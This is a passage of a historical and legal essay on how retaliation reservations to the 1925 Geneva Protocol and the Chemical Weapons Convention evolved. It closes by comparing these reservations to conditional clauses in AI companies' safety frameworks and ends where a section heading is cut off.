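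UNIDIR estimated the remaining 2 per cent at 500 to 800 tons, less than the smallest French security stockpile. But France had set a date for destroying its reserve, while the American plan made destruction depend on whether all countries capable of making chemical weapons joined the treaty. Nobody could say which countries those were. One suggestion was to count every state that produced certain industrial chemicals, which would have included states with no interest in weapons. A single hold-out could then have let both superpowers keep their gas indefinitely, and other governments feared that this uncertainty would discourage states from joining. American officials said the condition would encourage countries to join and help win approval in Congress.

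The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied within days. He welcomed the cuts but rejected the condition on the last 2 per cent. He also proposed that both countries stop production, destroy most or all of their stocks by bilateral agreement, and renounce use in all circumstances, which would have meant withdrawing their reservations to the Protocol. The United States refused to stop production. It also opposed destroying all stocks before the treaty came into force, arguing that other states would then have less reason to join.

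Neither offer was as generous as it sounded. An American law already required the army to destroy most of its older weapons by 1997, while the United States continued to make new ones. The Soviet Union had announced an end to production in 1987, but it had no plant to destroy its stock. Still, Shevardnadze had proposed an unconditional renunciation twenty months before Bush did.

| Proposal | What states could hold during the ten years | When the last weapons would go |
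|---|---|---|
| France, 1987 | A reserve of 1,000 to 2,000 tons for any party that wanted one | Years nine and ten |
| West Germany and Italy | Largest stocks cut to an agreed level by year five | Year ten |
| United States, 1989 | 2 per cent of American and Soviet stocks after year eight | Year ten, if all capable states had signed |
| Draft treaty, June 1992 | Shrinking stocks under international inspection | Year ten, unless the parties voted for an extension |

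That autumn American officials also considered asking for the right to keep producing chemical weapons after the treaty came into force, because they worried that the army would have no modern ones left for retaliation during the ten years. The proposal was close to the French idea that other delegations had just rejected, and the United States dropped it at a meeting in February 1990. The two governments still could not agree there on the 2 per cent or on lifting reservations. In June they agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, but the agreement never came into force.

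### Bush's announcement of 13 May 1991

Less than three months after the Gulf War over Kuwait ended, Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state". It also committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its whole stock within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. The United States thus dropped both its claim to keep the old reservation during the transition and its plan to hold back 2 per cent.

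The promise would take effect only when the treaty did, so the United States gave up nothing immediately. The Federation of American Scientists says the promise also required Russia to be a party to the treaty, but Bush's published statement does not include that condition.

In place of the 2 per cent, which had been meant to press countries to join, Bush proposed that parties refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with countries that stayed out. Those countries would no longer delay American disarmament, but they would lose access to chemicals that their industries might need.

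The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the chairman of the drafting committee, attributes the ban without reservations to "compromises and concessions in summer 1991" but does not name the governments that made them. The American concession was very probably the most important, since Bush had instructed his delegation to present his decisions at the session that opened on 14 May 1991. By January 1992 the draft contained the words "never under any circumstances".

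The ten-year deadline came into doubt in February 1992, when the Russian foreign minister told the Conference that his country could not be sure of meeting it and might find it hard to ratify the convention. The chairman feared that a simple extension to fifteen years would alarm everyone else, so he kept ten years as the rule but let parties destroy their weapons more slowly at first and faster later. A party that still could not finish would have to ask all the others for more time, explain its difficulties and accept extra inspection.

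The final treaty limited any extension of the ten-year destruction deadline to five years. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well past that limit. The ban on use was therefore in force alongside declared stocks for 26 years instead of ten.

### Why governments gave up retaliation

Delegations gave two fairly clear reasons for dropping the old reservations. They said that a treaty meant to end chemical warfare could not permit some of it, and that all parties should have the same rights. Developing countries made the second point most often, since few of them had chemical weapons. But most delegations already held these views in 1989, when the United States and France were resisting them, so the reasons for the end of that resistance in 1991 must mostly be inferred.

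UNIDIR pointed out that the right to retaliate would be worthless in the long run, once the stocks were gone. This argument was weaker for the transition, when the weapons would still exist, but inspection would hinder retaliation during that period. Article IV of the June 1992 draft required each party to open its stores to inspectors and allowed it to move a weapon only to a place where it would be destroyed. A government that wanted to retaliate with gas would have to break those rules in front of the inspectors. UNIDIR had already asked in 1989 how anyone could use a stock under permanent surveillance for retaliation.

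Inspection also mattered because a state is unlikely to give up its right to retaliate if it cannot find out whether its enemies have disarmed. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at destruction sites in 1982 and 1984, and dropped most of its remaining objections to Western demands in 1987. The United States would almost certainly not have accepted an unconditional ban without these changes, but they were not enough by themselves, since it defended its reservation for years afterwards. Delegations also agreed that no inspection system could detect every violation.

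The BWC supplied a model, and its "never in any circumstances" differs from the CWC's phrase by one word. Its influence on the drafters is likely but hard to measure, because they had known the BWC's wording since 1972 and the 1989 draft did not use it.

Bush himself gave Iraq as the reason. His statement begins with the threat of gas in the Gulf, and the National Defense University's *US Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes an earlier speech to the UN in which he condemned Saddam Hussein's "genocidal poison gas war" against the Kurds. But the usual argument for keeping gas is also that a hostile government has it. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* made that argument during Bush's presidency and listed deterrence by threat of retaliation as its first recommendation.

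The United States probably gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons because of how the Gulf War ended. It and its allies had defeated an army with a large chemical arsenal without using gas. In January 1991 Bush had warned Saddam that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" to a chemical attack, without specifying what that would be. Iraq did not use gas against coalition forces. Nobody can be sure that the warning was the reason, but American commanders had little cause to think that they would have done better with chemical shells. The United States also had nuclear weapons, as it had when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

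The unconditional ban was thus partly the product of a bargain between Moscow and Washington. In 1989 Moscow offered to renounce retaliation if Washington did the same, and it would probably have kept its reservation if Washington had insisted on keeping its own. Each side needed to know that the other would accept the rule before it would do so itself, but once the rule was in force, it applied to each side regardless of what the other did.

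### What took the place of retaliation

In the August 1989 draft, Article XII dealt with the relation to other treaties, and sanctions appeared only in an appendix of unfinished work. By January 1992 the draft had a separate article on compliance and sanctions, added in the same period as the words "never under any circumstances". The chairman's note from the Conference on Disarmament describes this article and Article X, on assistance, as "built-in safeguards" for cases where a state broke its basic obligations.

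Article IX lets a party that suspects another of cheating demand an explanation within ten days, or request an inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse. This "challenge inspection" goes back to the American draft of 1984, which gave 48 hours' notice and covered government sites but let private owners decline. The Soviet Union objected that most American chemical plants were private. In the final version, the Executive Council, a committee of 41 parties, can stop an inspection within twelve hours if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous or abusive. The inspected state may also shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

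The Iran–Iraq war had shown how easily a host government could keep investigators out. Article IX formally removes that power, but no party requested a challenge inspection under it in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Article X covers assistance to victims of chemical weapons. Pakistan, Argentina and other developing countries wanted a firm duty to help any party that faced a chemical attack or the threat of one. Most Western governments wanted help to be voluntary. UNIDIR gave an example of their concern, that a state might have to assist a hostile neighbour against one of its own allies. The compromise obliges every party to contribute something but lets it choose between paying into a fund, agreeing in advance to supply equipment, and declaring what it would offer in an emergency.

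A party that has suffered an attack can ask the OPCW for gas masks, antidotes, detectors and decontamination equipment. Investigators must start within 24 hours and normally report within another 72, after which the Council decides on further help by a simple majority. The help does not include weapons or troops, so although it might have saved many lives in Iran, it would not have stopped Iraqi aircraft.

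Under Article XII, the parties can punish a violator by suspending its rights in the organisation, recommending collective measures such as sanctions, and taking the gravest cases to the UN Security Council. They cannot order anyone to use force, and any of the five permanent members can veto action by the Security Council. The parties first suspended a member's rights in April 2021, when they voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's voting rights. Syria had joined in 2013, and investigators had found that its air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

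These arrangements are slower than retaliation and rely on other governments' willingness to act, but a victim's duty not to use gas no longer depends on who used it first. Under the treaty, a victim also keeps its general right to defend itself by lawful means. The United States attacked a Syrian air base with cruise missiles in 2017, and it never suggested that Syria's use of gas permitted anyone to reply with gas.

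### The reciprocity that remained

Negotiators removed reciprocity from the duty not to use chemical weapons but kept it elsewhere in the treaty. In 1989 most delegations expected the treaty to enter into force after 60 ratifications. Britain wanted the ratifying states to include every state that had declared chemical weapons, and the United States at one time wanted them to include every state capable of making such weapons. Either rule would have let particular governments block the treaty from entering into force for everyone else, as the BWC's entry-into-force rule had done.

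Article XXI requires 65 ratifications and does not require any particular country to ratify. A government could still wait to see whether enough others would join, but no single government could hold up the treaty. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which started the 180-day period before the treaty entered into force. Neither Russia nor the United States had ratified by then.

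Trade also remained conditional, much as Bush had proposed. Three years after the convention entered into force, parties had to stop trading with non-parties in listed chemicals, including important ingredients of nerve and mustard gas. This restriction does not change the parties' duty not to use gas, which protects non-parties too.

The largest remaining condition is the right to withdraw. Some delegations wanted to forbid withdrawal, or at least forbid it during the ten-year destruction period. Others suggested a "pause" after four, five or eight years, when parties could review progress and withdraw. Another proposal would have ended the treaty's obligations if, 90 days after the destruction period, the parties could not declare that all chemical weapons were gone. If negotiators had accepted it, the CWC would have lapsed in 2007, when Russia and the United States still had chemical weapons.

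Article XVI follows the BWC's withdrawal clause. A party may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties, the Executive Council, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, what those events are, but it needs no one's approval. A chemical attack by an enemy would qualify, and a neighbour's secret chemical arsenal might too.

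A state that wants to retaliate in kind can therefore still lawfully withdraw from the CWC, but it would have to announce its intention and remain bound for three months. It should also have no chemical weapons and no troops trained to use them. Under Article XVI, withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under the Protocol, so whether it could then use gas might depend on whether its old reservation had survived. Delegations disagreed about that in 1989, and the final text does not resolve the question.

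In the 1920s, states had used reservations to the Geneva Protocol to keep a right to retaliate. Article XXII of the CWC prevents this by providing that the treaty's articles "shall not be subject to reservations". States may attach reservations to the technical annexes only if those reservations are compatible with the treaty's purpose. In 1989 negotiators were still considering several options, including saying nothing about reservations. The general law of treaties would then have applied, and each government would have judged for itself whether a right to retaliate was compatible with the treaty's purpose. Sweden wanted an explicit ban on reservations about use. The final rule is broader and leaves less room for dispute. It does not affect reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which is a separate treaty.

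### The Senate debate of 1997

Bush signed the CWC in January 1993, a week before leaving office. In a statement from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he called it "truly stabilizing and nondiscriminatory". The Senate did not vote on it until April 1997, days before it entered into force, and the debate over retaliation resumed.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* that the Senate should press the administration to withdraw the treaty and negotiate another. The new treaty would let the United States keep chemical weapons to deter Russia, Iraq and North Korea, and would exempt it from international inspection. Opponents of the CWC also argued that the countries most likely to use gas would stay out of the treaty or cheat, leaving the United States unable to respond in kind.

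American law already required the army to destroy most of the stock, whatever the Senate decided. Supporters therefore replied that rejecting the treaty would leave the United States without a useful chemical deterrent and without the right to inspect anyone else. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, had told senators that the country would rely on protective equipment and the threat of overwhelming military force, a position the Gulf War had made more credible.

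The supporters had the better argument, at least for the United States. The new treaty Heritage wanted would have had to either give other states the same right to a stock or ask them to accept an American exception. Other governments had rejected a French proposal for the first in 1988, and had resisted the second when the United States tried to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile. But the opponents were right that some dangerous countries would not join soon and that membership would not guarantee compliance. Syria, for example, did not join until 2013 and violated the treaty after joining.

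The resolution that reached the Senate floor included conditions that made American ratification depend on other countries joining first, a kind of condition familiar to Austen Chamberlain in the 1920s. One would have delayed ratification until Russia ratified, and another until states with suspected chemical weapons programmes, such as Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, had joined. The second would have kept the United States out for decades, because Iraq did not join until 2009 and North Korea never has. The Senate removed both conditions and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

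The Senate kept 28 other conditions. The president had to certify that the treaty did not restrict certain uses of tear gas that the United States had protected in 1975, such as rescuing pilots. He also had to inform the other parties that the Senate retained its constitutional right to attach reservations, despite Article XXII. Another condition forbade inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, which comes close to being a reservation. None of the 28 kept a right to retaliate with gas. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reprints the certification that President Bill Clinton sent to Congress the next day, when the United States ratified. The treaty came into force four days later.

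Clinton had won over Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, partly by promising to use the exit clause if necessary. In a letter on the day of the vote, he addressed the fear that other parties would use the treaty's articles on assistance and trade to spread chemical weapons technology. He wrote that if this endangered American security, he would regard it as an extraordinary event under Article XVI and be prepared to withdraw.

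## 1972 to 2026: which reservations were lifted and which remain

The CWC did not cancel the old reservations to the Protocol, so each government had to decide whether to lift its own. Eighteen states have lifted theirs completely, counting Czechoslovakia as one. Ireland was the first, in 1972, and Portugal the latest, in 2014. Another 23 states still have reservations that they made or expressly kept, although South Korea has lifted part of its own. A further 19 may have inherited one from a state they once belonged to.

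No state has joined the Protocol with a reservation since Algeria in January 1992. Verdragenbank shows that Honduras joined on 18 June 2025, the day after the Protocol's centenary, and Andorra in April 2026, both without reservations. Their accessions bring the number of parties to 148.

### The chronology

| Year | Lifted completely | Lifted in part |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Ireland | |
| 1986 | Australia | |
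| 1989 | New Zealand | |
| 1990 | Czechoslovakia, Mongolia | |
| 1991 | Bulgaria, Chile, Romania | Britain and Canada (biological retaliation) |
| 1992 | Spain | |
| 1995 | Netherlands | |
| 1996 | France, South Africa | |
| 1997 | Belgium | |
| 1999 | Canada, Estonia | |
| 2001 | Russia | |
| 2002 | Britain | South Korea (biological retaliation) |
| 2003 | | Portugal (the retaliation reservation) |
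| 2014 | Portugal | |

Almost all the reservations that governments have lifted date from before the Second World War. The Dutch treaty series lists 19 states with reservations in September 1939, and all except India and Iraq have since lifted theirs. Among states that made reservations after the war, only Mongolia has lifted its reservation completely. Zanders writes that most parties have withdrawn their reservations, which is true of the pre-war group but not of all states that made reservations.

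There is no exact count of the remaining reservations because the official lists differ. The Swiss government's *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants, toxiques* (1925) includes a list of parties, updated in July 2020, that marks 18 of them for reservations or declarations. The 18 include Britain and Australia, which had lifted their reservations years earlier. The list does not mark China, which in 1952 promised to observe the Protocol only if other parties did, or Fiji and the Solomon Islands, which expressly kept Britain's reservations after independence. NTI counts Bahrain and Cambodia among the states with reservations, but the Swiss list marks neither.

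Some of the 23 reservations also have little to do with retaliation. According to an American list of the parties from the early 1990s, Syria's reservation says only that joining the Protocol does not mean recognising Israel. Probably about 20 states have themselves reserved a right to retaliate and have not completely lifted that reservation.

Cambodia's position is especially unclear. In 1983 a coalition government in exile joined the Protocol in the country's name, with a reservation recorded in the UN's treaty series. Thirteen states, including France, objected that this government had no power to join. Ten years later the restored Kingdom of Cambodia declared, without conditions, that it considered itself bound by the Protocol. If the 1983 accession was invalid, the reservation probably was too.

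### Who gave up the right, and when

Zanders explains the withdrawals as an effort to avoid contradicting the BWC and the CWC. This explanation fits the later withdrawals better than the earlier ones. Nine of the 18 governments, beginning with Ireland and ending with Spain, had lifted their reservations completely before anyone signed the CWC in January 1993. The BWC gave them a reason to give up retaliation with germs, but they also gave up retaliation with gas, which no other treaty yet banned. They could have lifted their reservations only for biological weapons, as Britain and Canada did in 1991.

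Most of the nine gave up little by lifting their reservations. None of them later declared a chemical arsenal under the CWC. Four, Czechoslovakia, Mongolia, Bulgaria and Romania, lifted theirs in 1990 and 1991, as communist rule was ending and the new governments were revising much of their predecessors' foreign policy.

States that had owned chemical weapons were far more reluctant to lift their reservations. Eight countries have declared stocks under the CWC: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, which is widely understood to be South Korea. Six of the eight had retaliation reservations, and only Russia has lifted its reservation completely. The other five have destroyed their declared weapons but kept at least part of the legal claim to use chemical weapons in retaliation.

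These governments probably keep their reservations for two reasons, whose weight varies by country: they want the option to retaliate if the CWC fails, and lifting a reservation takes officials' time without an obvious benefit to a CWC party. The first reason may matter more to India and South Korea, which have armed rivals next door. The American reservation was part of the terms on which the Senate approved the Protocol in 1974, so a president who wanted to lift it might have to ask the Senate again. Jordan, Kuwait and Libya each reserved a right to retaliate in the same document in which they refused to recognise Israel. They can withdraw one statement and keep the other, but may prefer not to reopen the document at all.

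Portugal's case supports the explanation that states kept reservations through neglect. It lifted its retaliation reservation in 2003 but kept its parties-only reservation for another 11 years, even though it had nothing to gain from a reservation that merely repeated the Protocol's own text.

### How a government lifts a reservation

Ireland withdrew its reservations by notifying France, with effect from 10 February 1972. The UN's treaty series records that the UN registered the change on 9 August at France's request. Ireland had therefore given up its right to retaliate with biological weapons two months before the BWC opened for signature.

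Britain's ambassador announced on 27 September 1991, at the third review conference of the BWC, that the government would give up its right to retaliate in kind against a biological attack. Hansard (1991) records that Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed this to Parliament three weeks later. Canada made the same change that year. Both countries kept the right to retaliate with gas, so their reservations resembled the one the United States had made in 1975.

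Canada and Britain gave up nothing they could lawfully have used when they lifted the biological part of their reservations, because the BWC had already made the right to retaliate with germs almost unusable. The same then happened with gas. The CWC came into force in April 1997, and Canada lifted the rest of its reservation only in 1999 and Britain in 2002. Britain had abandoned its own chemical weapons in the 1950s, so even before 1997 it could have retaliated quickly only with American ones.

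South Korea took the first of these steps in 2002, giving up retaliation only with the biological agents that the BWC covers, and has not taken the second. By then it had belonged to the CWC for five years, so its remaining right to retaliate with gas was as unusable as the one it had given up. The most likely reason for keeping it is North Korea, which has never joined the CWC and which South Korea believes has a large chemical arsenal. The two countries joined the Protocol within a week of each other in December 1988, both with reservations.

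Serbia's reservation, inherited from Yugoslavia, still stands. Its parliament voted to withdraw the reservation in May 2009, and the government announced the withdrawal in 2010. But the government reportedly never notified France, and a withdrawal has no effect without written notice to the other parties.

A Serbian government that tried to use the reservation would nevertheless have a weak case. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests, although no treaty required it to stop. The court asked whether France had meant to bind itself. Other states could argue that Serbia also meant to bind itself when it announced the withdrawal, and that they were entitled to rely on that announcement.

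President Boris Yeltsin said in January 1992 that Russia was giving up the Soviet right to retaliate with biological weapons. Russia formally withdrew the reservation nine years later, for chemical weapons as well.

### Inherited reservations

When a colony becomes independent, it can join its former ruler's treaties in two ways. It can accede as a new party, with only the reservations it chooses to make. Or it can notify the depositary that it is continuing the old membership, which lawyers call succession. A 1978 convention on succession presumes that a state that succeeds to a treaty keeps its predecessor's reservations unless it states otherwise.

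This presumption accounts for most of the 19 doubtful cases. Jamaica, Malta and Mauritius succeeded to the Protocol and said nothing about Britain's reservations, so on this view they still have them. Kenya and Ghana, which were also British colonies, acceded as new parties and have none. Barbados succeeded in 1976 but expressly rejected the British reservations. Indonesia would have inherited the narrower Dutch reservation, which allowed retaliation only with gas. The Netherlands lifted its reservation in 1995, but that did not change Indonesia's position.

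The states that emerged from Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union also differ in whether they have reservations. Croatia and Slovenia acceded without reservations, while Serbia succeeded to Yugoslavia's membership and inherited its reservation. Ukraine succeeded to the Soviet membership in 2003 and may therefore have kept the Soviet reservation, which Russia had lifted in 2001. Moldova, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan acceded as new parties and have none.

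There are good reasons to be cautious about counting these states. Few governments have joined the 1978 convention, which came into force only in 1996, after most of the successions. Its rule was written for former colonies, so applying it to Serbia or Ukraine requires an analogy. The American list from the early 1990s shows Britain's reservations for Fiji and Grenada but not for Malta or Mauritius. It also shows them for Singapore and Botswana, which Verdragenbank does not list as parties.

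Most of these governments also probably never chose to reserve a right to retaliate. Most had no chemical weapons and said nothing on the subject. A short letter to France would remove the doubt, and the main reason a small foreign ministry hasn't sent one is probably that nobody there has thought of it.

### Pressure to finish the job

The BWC's parties began to press for the withdrawal of reservations at the September 1991 review conference, and Britain made its announcement on the day the conference adopted its final declaration. The parties made the request more plainly at the next review conference, in 1996. Nicholas Sims, a critic of the BWC negotiations, later argued that they had thereby accepted a collective commitment. In *Consensus, commitment, completion* (2003), he proposed that they fulfil it by 26 March 2005, the thirtieth anniversary of the BWC's entry into force.

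Sims argued for a deadline because a government can lift a reservation once and be done, whereas keeping a promise to obey a treaty requires continual vigilance. He wrote that much had already been done, but some major military powers and several weaker states had still not acted, either intentionally or "simply by default". He also pointed out that almost all the reservations treated biological and chemical weapons alike, so pressure under the BWC would also help the CWC.

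The deadline had little effect. Since 2003, only Portugal has lifted any reservation, and Serbia's attempt to do so is unfinished. The European Union's efforts also produced few results. In 2002 it decided to lobby other governments to withdraw their reservations, while two of its own members, Britain and Portugal, still had them. Britain lifted its remaining reservations that year, and Portugal followed. But Cyprus and Malta, which joined the Union in 2004, are still among the states that may have inherited British reservations.

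The UN General Assembly has for decades called on states to withdraw their reservations, in a resolution that it now adopts every two years. The vote was 163 to none with 5 abstentions in 2000, and 182 to none with 2 abstentions in 2020. The latest version, *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), addresses states that "continue to maintain reservations" but names no country, sets no deadline and does not distinguish between chemical and biological weapons.

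The vote on 2 December 2024 was 181 to none, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. The record does not name the abstainers, but in earlier years they were usually Israel and the United States, both of which have reservations. There is also no recorded reason for the abstentions. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a guide to the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists Ukraine as the only country that explained its vote on this resolution.

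The resolution has no legal force and governments give up nothing by supporting it, so the large majority is less impressive than it looks. Only 12 of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour, so at least 11 of the 23 states with reservations must have voted for an appeal addressed to themselves. Several states did something similar in 1969, when they supported a resolution against all use of chemical weapons but kept their right to retaliate. Still, the large majority shows that hardly any government is willing to defend these reservations in public.

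The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the matter at its next discussion, in the session that opened in September 2026.

### What a surviving reservation still does

A retaliation reservation does not permit a party to the CWC to use gas, because the reservation can release the state only from its obligations under the Protocol.

The reservation can still help the party's enemies, because they can invoke it too. Libya is a party to the CWC and still has a retaliation reservation, while Egypt has never joined the CWC and made no reservation to the Protocol. Suppose the two were at war and an ally of Libya attacked Egyptian troops with gas. Egypt could then rely on Libya's reservation to argue that the Protocol no longer barred Egypt from using gas against Libyan troops, even though Libya had used none. The CWC would still forbid Libya to respond with gas.

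A CWC party therefore has a selfish reason to lift its reservation, even if it doubts that its enemies will keep their promises. But very few states remain outside the CWC, so the case is unlikely to arise often, which may be why the argument has persuaded so few governments.

Libya joined the CWC in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Angola in 2015. Israel and North Korea are now the only states outside the convention that have retaliation reservations, and theirs still have a direct effect.

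Israel's reservation is the broader of the two. It applies when an enemy's forces or allies violate the Protocol, and also when irregular forces, groups or individuals operating from the enemy's territory do so. A gas attack by a militia based in a neighbouring country could therefore release Israel from the Protocol towards that country, even if that country's government had not approved the attack. Israel has not joined the BWC either, so no other treaty clearly bars it from retaliating with biological weapons. It signed the CWC in 1993 but has not ratified it. A signatory must generally avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose even before ratifying it, and using gas would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

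North Korea has belonged to the BWC since 1987, so it may not lawfully possess biological weapons, even for retaliation. It never signed the CWC. Under the treaties alone, it may make and store any quantity of chemical weapons and use them against an enemy that has violated the Protocol.

### Leaving the CWC

A state that withdraws from the CWC remains bound by the Protocol, and its old reservation could then matter again. In 1989 negotiators disagreed about whether the reservations would survive the new treaty. They probably do. A government that joins the CWC accepts a heavier duty, but it does not send France the written notice required to withdraw a reservation. States also kept lifting their reservations after 1997, which would have been pointless if joining the CWC had already cancelled them.

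If the United States and Russia both left the CWC and an enemy then used gas, the American reservation would release the United States from the Protocol's ban on chemical weapons. Russia lifted its reservation in 2001, so it would have to rely on the narrower and less certain grounds of suspension or reprisal.

Russia could not easily reinstate its reservation. A state makes reservations when it joins a treaty, and it cannot normally add one later if other parties object. Russia would have to leave the Protocol and rejoin on new terms, but the Protocol has no withdrawal clause. North Yemen, which had joined without reservations in March 1971, tried to add one without leaving by sending France a second accession in September 1973. The validity of that reservation is doubtful, because an unconditional promise would mean very little if states could freely add conditions later.

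Lifting a reservation is thus harder to undo than joining the CWC, which a party can leave on 90 days' notice. Although lifting a reservation has no immediate effect, it improves the rule that would apply if the CWC, the stronger treaty, failed.

Governments sometimes leave arms treaties when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. Some countries, such as Singapore and Belarus, belong to the CWC but not to the Protocol. If one of them left the CWC, only customary law would prohibit it from using gas.

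### Whether customary law fills the gap

The evidence that customary international law forbids the first use of gas is now very strong. The clearest test came on 21 August 2013, when a sarin nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the CWC. It was a party to the Protocol, but the Protocol binds parties only in wars with one another, so it did not clearly protect Syrians from an attack in a civil war. The UN Security Council still condemned the attack as a violation of international law, and it most likely meant customary law.

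In 1995 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found a general consensus that the ban on chemical weapons also applied to conflicts within a single country. The International Committee of the Red Cross reached the same conclusion in its 2005 study of customary law. The lawyers Jillian Blake and Aqsa Mahmud objected that governments had repeatedly used gas in internal conflicts, and that few treaties or national laws banned this. Their objection concerns civil wars, so it gives little support to a state that wants to use gas first against another country.

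Whether customary law bans chemical retaliation is harder to establish. Almost every country has joined the CWC and promised never to use gas in any circumstances, but these countries may refrain from retaliation only because the treaty requires it, not because they think the law requires it of everyone. Richard Baxter, the Harvard lawyer with whom Kalshoven had corresponded, pointed out in 1970 that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside to show what the law would be without it. The most relevant evidence on chemical retaliation is therefore the practice of the few states outside the CWC, and there is too little of it to prove much.

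The Syrian case doesn't settle the matter either, because the Security Council was not dealing with a reply to an earlier gas attack. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court is more helpful. Its definition of war crimes borrows the Protocol's language on poisonous gases, as Zanders notes, and has no exception for retaliation. A commander who ordered a reply in kind could therefore face prosecution if the court had jurisdiction. But Israel, North Korea and the United States do not belong to the court, and a defendant might still argue that a lawful reprisal is not a crime.

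International law exempts a state from a new customary rule if the state objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. Israel or North Korea could claim this exemption, but a reservation to the Protocol is weak evidence of such an objection, since it limits a treaty duty without disputing that a wider rule exists. Abstaining on a General Assembly resolution is even weaker evidence.

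If customary international law binds both states, their reservations have much less legal effect than their wording suggests. Either state could then defend retaliation with gas only as a reprisal, which it could argue without a reservation. Lawyers have not settled whether custom now forbids reprisals with gas. If it does, that defence would fail too.

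## 2023 to 2026: where AI limits depend on what rivals do

No treaty limits how capable an AI system a government or company may build. Most existing limits are promises that AI companies make about their own models. Governments have issued a few joint statements, and some require companies by law to publish safety plans. Many of the company promises weaken if a competitor takes less care, much as the Geneva Protocol's ban could lapse if an enemy used gas. In a promise, as in a treaty, a condition about what others do can affect when a duty begins, whom it covers, what happens after a breach and how a party leaves.

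### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. One such capability is helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

OpenAI has the closest equivalent to a retaliation reservation. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains a clause, added in April 2025, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

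These limits make the clause narrower than Britain's reservation of 1930 and more like a proportionate reprisal. But a reprisal puts pressure on the violator, whereas lowering OpenAI's own standards gives a careless company no reason to improve. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. A rival that never promised anything can still trigger the clause, just as a non-party's use of gas could trigger some of the old reservations.

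Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. OpenAI has since written a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but says the earlier framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them in the first place might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It has revised the framework twice since, and announced the latest change, a new set of "tracked" capability levels, on 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the revised framework still relied on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. So if Google did make its safeguards depend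 on its rivals', it would largely decide for itself whether the rivals had met the condition.

All three companies have also signed a promise that makes no exception for careless competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. But the promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own limits, so a company can avoid breaking it by choosing a higher limit.

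### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the policy's central promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

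That promise was never quite unconditional. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a provision closer to OpenAI's later clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

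On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company gave up the commitment because it expected rivals to be careless, whereas even the broadest retaliation reservations applied only after a violation.

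An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

### The conditions in the new policy

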